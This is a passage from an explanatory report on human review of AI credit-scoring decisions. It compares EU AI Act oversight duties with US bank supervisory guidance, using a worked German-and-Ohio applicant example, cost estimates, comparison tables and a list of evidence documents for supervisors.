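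The bank should recognize a request for human review however the customer words it. A customer who writes "This must be a mistake, can somebody please look at it?" is asking for human review, even if she has never heard of the directive. The bank should accept requests by phone, letter and app, and a chatbot should pass them on rather than try to settle them. Refusals based on suspected money laundering go to the compliance team, because the bank may have to withhold part of the explanation.

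Many people will not know they can ask. Consumer Reports found that 60 percent of Americans were unaware lenders may use AI in credit decisions. A US bank that offers reviews voluntarily should mention them in every refusal letter. If it offers them only to people who phone and complain, confident customers will get second chances that others don't.

The fresh reviewer needs at least as much authority as the person who would normally approve a loan of that size, and should not report to the employee who declined it. Pay also matters. Under the new German law, the pay of staff who assess consumers' creditworthiness may not depend on the number or share of applications they approve. The rule doesn't expressly cover pay for closing files quickly, which can also discourage overrides.

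The reviewer should read the customer's explanation and documents before reading the first decision. They should then correct any wrong data and run the score again, if possible without a new credit enquiry, because some enquiries can lower a person's score. They should assess what the score leaves out only after these steps.

The reply should answer the customer's argument. If she wrote that a debt on her report belongs to somebody else, a letter that only repeats "existing debts" suggests that nobody read her message. If the bank reverses its decision, it should offer her the interest rate from the date of the original application, so that she doesn't pay for the bank's mistake.

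The bank also needs enough staff to review these decisions. If it declines 90,000 applications a month and 5 percent of those applicants ask for a review (the share in the German estimate), it will receive 4,500 requests a month. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 1,125 hours, or the time of about eight full-time employees. At a more realistic 30 minutes each, the bank would need about 16 employees.

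### One applicant in Germany and in Ohio

Suppose a woman applies for an unsecured loan of 10,000 on 11 January 2027. The bank has a cut-off score of 640 and sends applications that score from 620 to 659 to a reviewer. She scores 612, so the system declines her overnight. The main reasons are three missed payments in early 2025 and heavy use of her credit card. She missed the payments because she was in hospital. Her credit report omits her card's limit, which makes the card look almost fully used.

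In Germany, the bank tells her about the refusal on 12 January. In the message, it explains that software assessed her application, that she can ask for a person, and how she can contest the result. It also gives her the address of a debt advice service.

On 14 January she phones and asks for a review. The bank sends her the main reasons and the data it used. She replies with her payslips from 2025, a letter from the hospital and a card statement showing a €5,000 limit. An employee who isn't involved in the decision removes the letter from the file and tells her the bank can't use it.

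The reviewer enters the correct card limit, and her score rises to 634, which is still below the cut-off but within the review band. The payslips show that her income dropped from January to March 2025 and recovered in April, and she has made every payment in the 21 months since. The reviewer approves the loan, which is a low-side override, and the bank writes to her on 25 January, before its deadline of 14 February.

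If the reviewer had confirmed the refusal, the letter would have had to explain the result in terms she could follow, and she could have complained to the data protection authority. She can separately ask the credit bureau to correct the missing limit and explain its own score.

In Ohio, the bank must notify her by 10 February and also does so on 12 January. The notice gives two reasons: missed payments and card balances that are high relative to their limits. It names the credit bureau and explains how to dispute the credit report. When she phones to ask for a person, the bank can lawfully refuse, because federal law gives her no right to one and Ohio has no rule like Colorado's.

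She can still dispute the missing limit. If she files the dispute on 14 January, the bureau will usually have to finish its investigation by 13 February, and she can then apply again with a corrected report. Her new score of 634 would send her application to a reviewer under the bank's own referral rules. She would then have the same chance as the German applicant, about a month later, but only if she had worked out from the phrase "high card balances compared with limits" that a limit was missing.

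If the Ohio bank reviews refusals voluntarily, it can reach the same result in January. The applicant sends the card statement and asks the bank in writing to consider her stay in hospital. The bank keeps that request on file, and the reviewer may then read the hospital letter. If the reviewer still declines her because her rent has just doubled, the first notice no longer describes the decision. Her corrected score was in the middle band, so the bank should send a new notice with reasons from both the score and the review, including the rent.

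## One protocol for both regimes: where the requirements coincide and where they differ

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require banks to have competent people oversee the AI systems that score consumers for credit, and those people must be able to override a result or stop the system. US bank supervisors suggest some of the same controls in their guidance but require none of them. A bank can use many of the same controls in both markets because nothing in the US guidance conflicts with the EU duties.

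The two regimes also address different harms. In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, while Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. When a bank wrongly declines an applicant, a US model-risk team is therefore mainly concerned with the bank's lost earnings, whereas the EU rules mainly address the harm to them.

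### The two regimes side by side

The US column combines the April guidance with the framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November.

| | EU AI Act | US supervisory guidance | What this means for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | No enforceable standards | An EU supervisor can order a bank to add an override function, but a US examiner first needs a broken law or an unsafe practice. |
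| Trigger | The system's intended purpose | How much the model matters to the bank, and what could go wrong | A model for a tiny consumer portfolio is high-risk in the EU but may be immaterial in the US. |
| Systems covered | AI that scores people for credit, among other listed uses | Complex statistical models of all kinds, plus AI agents in the OCC framework | A model that rates companies normally falls under the US guidance but not Article 14. |
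| Ability to override | Overseers must be able to reverse any individual result | Nothing in April; the OCC describes human approval and intervention as options | Only the EU rules oblige a bank to have a way to reopen a single decline. |
| Ability to stop | A stop button or similar procedure | Nothing in April; under the OCC framework, a bank may test how it would suspend a system | One rehearsed procedure can cover both markets. |
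| Competence | Competence, training, authority and support for overseers | Expertise, independence and standing for people who challenge models | The wording is similar, but it applies to different staff. |
| Automation bias | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | Not in the April guidance | A model can pass a US validation even if its reviewers accept every result. |
| Records | Automatic logs for at least six months | A model inventory and documentation, for no set period | Other laws often require longer, such as 25 months for consumer applications under Regulation B. |
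| Generative AI | Covered if its purpose is to score people for credit | Outside the April guidance, but a main subject of the OCC framework | The same tool can face the EU's full high-risk duties and no US model guidance. |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None for departing from guidance | US penalties come from other laws, such as those on fair lending. |
| Dates | 2 December 2027 | In effect since April and November 2026 | A bank has about a year to prepare for the EU duties, and longer for older systems it does not redesign. |

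For generative AI, the EU rules that apply also depend on what the supplier says about its product. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's draft guidance would place general-purpose tools under the high-risk duties unless their suppliers consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A supplier that prohibits credit scoring in its contract but advertises "faster loan decisions" would risk bringing its tool under those duties.

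The US penalties row may change because of two OCC actions dated 27 August. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and a proposal on supervisory warnings for breaking the law.

Private lawsuits are a separate risk. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The count was not limited to banks, and it probably started very low, since few companies used generative AI in 2021.

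### Do both regimes "require a human in the loop"?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human confirmation compulsory only for remote biometric identification, but compliance writers often claim that both regimes require a human in the loop. Some vendors go further. SupraWall's *Article 14: Human Oversight* advertises software that makes every high-risk action by an AI agent wait for explicit authorisation, which a bank may want but Article 14 does not require.

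The claim is even weaker for the US. The Morrison Foerster summary shows that the OCC accepts a human on the loop as an alternative to a human in the loop, depending on the use. The April guidance mentions neither arrangement.

Both regimes match controls to risk, but they set different minimums. A small EU lender can have simpler oversight than a large one, but it must still have some if its scoring system is high-risk. Under the US guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor it and watch for signs that it has become material.

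Both regimes also call for competent people with real influence. A statistician who can have a bank's scoring model rebuilt but never sees an application fits the American idea of effective challenge, while a reviewer who can reverse any decline but has no say over the model fits the EU's idea of an overseer. A bank with only one of them meets only one regime's expectations, even though it could truthfully tell either supervisor that it has "qualified people with authority".

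A bank could spend money on staff to approve every loan and still break EU law because they lack the training or authority to disagree with the system. Another bank could approve and decline most applicants automatically and comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, as long as its overseers can reverse any result and stop the system. It would still have to follow other EU laws, which let customers request human intervention and, from July 2027, will require it in some anti-money-laundering decisions.

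Some regulators doubt that a human in the loop is the right goal. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. Focusing on accountability makes sense for a system that takes thousands of small steps a minute. It helps a declined applicant less, because a named executive may be accountable for the system even if nobody has looked at the applicant's file.

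### What each side's file lacks

Suppose a bank builds a scoring model in New York and uses it to lend in Ohio and, through a subsidiary, in Germany. The AI Act applies to providers that supply systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The New York parent may therefore be the provider and need an authorised representative in the EU. The German subsidiary can also become a provider if it substantially modifies the model. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that this is a particular risk in finance, where firms often customise models or fine-tune them on their own data. The US guidance recommends only that a bank document, justify and evaluate its customisation of a vendor's model.

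If the bank wrote its protocol to satisfy the AI Act, it would still need several things in the US:

- **Reasons for refusals.** Ohio applicants are entitled to the specific, principal reasons, and after an override these must be the reviewer's reasons.
- **Independent validation.** Article 14 is about people who oversee a system in use. The US agencies also look for experts who are independent enough to criticise the model's assumptions.
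- **Models outside the AI Act.** The US guidance can also cover the models that rate companies or score money-laundering alerts.
- **Combined risk.** The US agencies want banks to consider what happens if several models depend on the same data. One faulty credit bureau feed could distort the credit score, the fraud score and the forecast of losses on the same day.

A US model-risk file has different gaps in the EU:

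- **Power over individual cases.** The file may prove that the model predicts defaults well without showing that anyone can reverse a particular decline.
- **A stop procedure and a duty to use it.** The US guidance requires neither, so the file may not show how staff would halt the system or when Article 26 obliges them to suspend it.
- **The reviewers themselves.** Model validators rarely record how many files a reviewer handles or whether training covers automation bias.
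- **Harm to applicants.** The bank needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, and it must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to assess them.
- **The provider's paperwork.** This includes technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database.

### One EU-standard protocol or a common core

The bank could apply its EU protocol everywhere and add what US law requires. This is simple to explain, and reviewers can move between countries with little retraining. It also prepares the bank for US states that adopt similar rules. But the bank would pay for controls that US law does not require.

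The largest cost might be reviews on request, which EU customers can demand under other laws. If the bank declines 30,000 Ohio applications a month and 5 percent of those applicants ask for a review, the 1,500 reviews cost €30,000 a month at 30 minutes each and €40 an hour. If one in ten leads to a loan with an expected profit of €120, the bank earns back €18,000, leaving a net cost of €12,000 a month, or €144,000 a year. The reviews would break even if one in six led to such a loan.

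Offering these reviews also creates a legal risk. If the bank tells Ohio applicants that a person will reconsider any refusal, and that person only confirms the score, the bank may have deceived them. The bank should not copy that promise from its German letters unless it has the staff to keep it.

Alternatively, the bank could use a common core of rules and add local ones. This costs less to operate, but the bank has to maintain two versions. If it changes its rules every month and spends 60 hours each time testing the second version, the testing takes 720 hours and costs €28,800 a year. Reviewers may also apply the wrong version. For example, an employee who normally handles Ohio files could use a German applicant's hospital letter, which EU law forbids. Two applicants with the same file would also have different chances of a second look, depending on where they live.

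A common core is the better choice for most banks, provided it goes beyond what both regimes require, which is almost nothing. The core should include a way to reopen any decision, a tested stop procedure, reason codes, full case records and regular tests of whether reviewers notice errors. These cost little more for two countries than for one, and a bank needs most of them anyway to find out whether its overrides help. The bank can then add impact assessments in Germany and adverse action reasons in Ohio. It could also offer reviews on request in Ohio for six months to see whether one in six leads to a profitable loan.

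Sharing the model itself is a separate decision. If the bank starts using its model in Germany before December 2027, the EU's high-risk duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Suppose American validators find in 2028 that the model underrates renters, and the bank rebuilds it for both countries. That rebuild would bring the German system under Articles 14 and 26. The bank could leave the German version unchanged, but it would then be knowingly scoring German applicants with a worse model. It is safer to have the EU controls ready before the first major rebuild.

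The EU rules on vendors can help the American side. The US agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, and they expect the bank to learn what it can through testing. In the EU, some suppliers must share technical information with whoever becomes responsible for a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the 2026 amendment set the same maximum fines for breaching these duties as for breaching Article 26. A bank that negotiates access to this information for Germany should also ask for the right to use it in its US validation.

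### Whether the two regimes will move closer

The case for convergence rests mostly on international bodies and examiners' practice. The FSB has consulted on sound practices for AI in finance, and its draft uses the term "human-on-the-loop", as the OCC does. The draft also covers limits on AI agents' actions and controls on their transactions. FSB practices are not binding, but national supervisors often draw on the same ideas in their own documents.

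Shankar, who responded to the consultation independently, objected that the draft does not address whether oversight is independent of the system. In one of the draft's examples, a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score, so no one would be alerted if the system misread a hospital letter or a payslip with high confidence. Neither the AI Act nor the US guidance expressly rules out this arrangement, so a bank could follow both and still miss such errors. The part of the bank's protocol that is common to both regimes should therefore include some reviews that happen regardless of the system's output, such as random samples.

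One current and one former US official give further reasons to expect some convergence. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that she was working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). She wants lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI, so any agreement she reached would probably not make US rules stricter. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance did not set rules (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). If Harker is right, US examiners and EU supervisors may ask banks many of the same questions under very different laws.

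Others expect the gap to persist or grow. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, describes "increasingly divergent international approaches" to model and AI risk. Hogan Lovells points to a deeper reason, the difference in purpose between banking supervision, which protects financial stability, and the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights. That difference already exists within the EU, and it is likely to be harder to overcome between the EU and the US, which share no legislation.

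Recent events support the second view. The EU postponed its duties but left Article 14 unchanged, while the US agencies withdrew their advice on overrides. In April the agencies also promised a request for information on AI, but it had not appeared in the OCC's list of bulletins by 2 December. EU and US supervisors may start using the same terms well before they impose the same obligations, so a bank should expect to need its local additions for years.

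Using generative AI carries risk even without US rules for it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* advises banks to "build your program around the risk, not the footnote". The footnote in question excludes generative AI from the April guidance. This advice is practical for a bank that also lends in the EU, because a tool excluded from the US guidance may be high-risk in Germany.

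### The evidence file

A supervisor who asks about human oversight will want to see documents. The bank can keep one file for both countries and mark which documents each supervisor needs:

| Document | Useful for | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Both | Each system's purpose, owner, version and known limits |
| Override policy and limits of authority | Both | Who may change a result, and on what grounds |
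| Case records | Both | What the reviewer saw, decided and wrote |
| Override results and tests with planted errors | Both | Whether reviewers improve decisions |
| Reports on rehearsed stops | Both | How long it takes to halt the system |
| Vendor contracts and technical documents | Both | What the bank knows about a model it did not build |
| Reviewers' training and caseloads | Mainly EU | Whether they have the competence and time to disagree |
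| Independent validation and its findings | Mainly US | Whether experts challenged the model and got it changed |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | EU only | Whom the system could harm, and what the bank will do about it |
| Conformity documents, registration and automatic logs | EU only | Whether the system meets the high-risk requirements |
| Notices telling applicants about the high-risk system | EU only | Whether people know that AI assessed them |
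| Adverse action notices and the reason codes behind them | US only | Whether the stated reasons match the decision |

A shared document may need an extra column or page for each regime. In the inventory, an EU supervisor will check the bank's role as provider or deployer, while a US examiner will check how much the bank relies on the model. In the override results, the US examiner may care most about the 12 defaults among 120 loans approved below the cut-off, while the EU supervisor may care more about how many wrong declines the reviewers caught in the planted-error test.

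Monitoring reports can be useful under both regimes, but EU providers need a formal plan for monitoring a system after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. That deadline leaves banks three months before the duties begin, so a provider should draft its plan now from its existing US monitoring reports and adjust the format later.

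The vendor documents may also need another review, because the OCC lists proposed guidance on third-party risk from September 2026 and a November announcement extending the comment period.

The bank may not be free to show the whole shared file to both supervisors. EU data protection law restricts sending German applicants' records to the US, so the bank should give an American examiner anonymised examples or statistics unless it has a legal basis for the transfer. US supervisors generally restrict banks from passing on examination reports. The bank should keep those reports and any suspicious activity reports out of the shared file, and record only the changes it made to its own controls.
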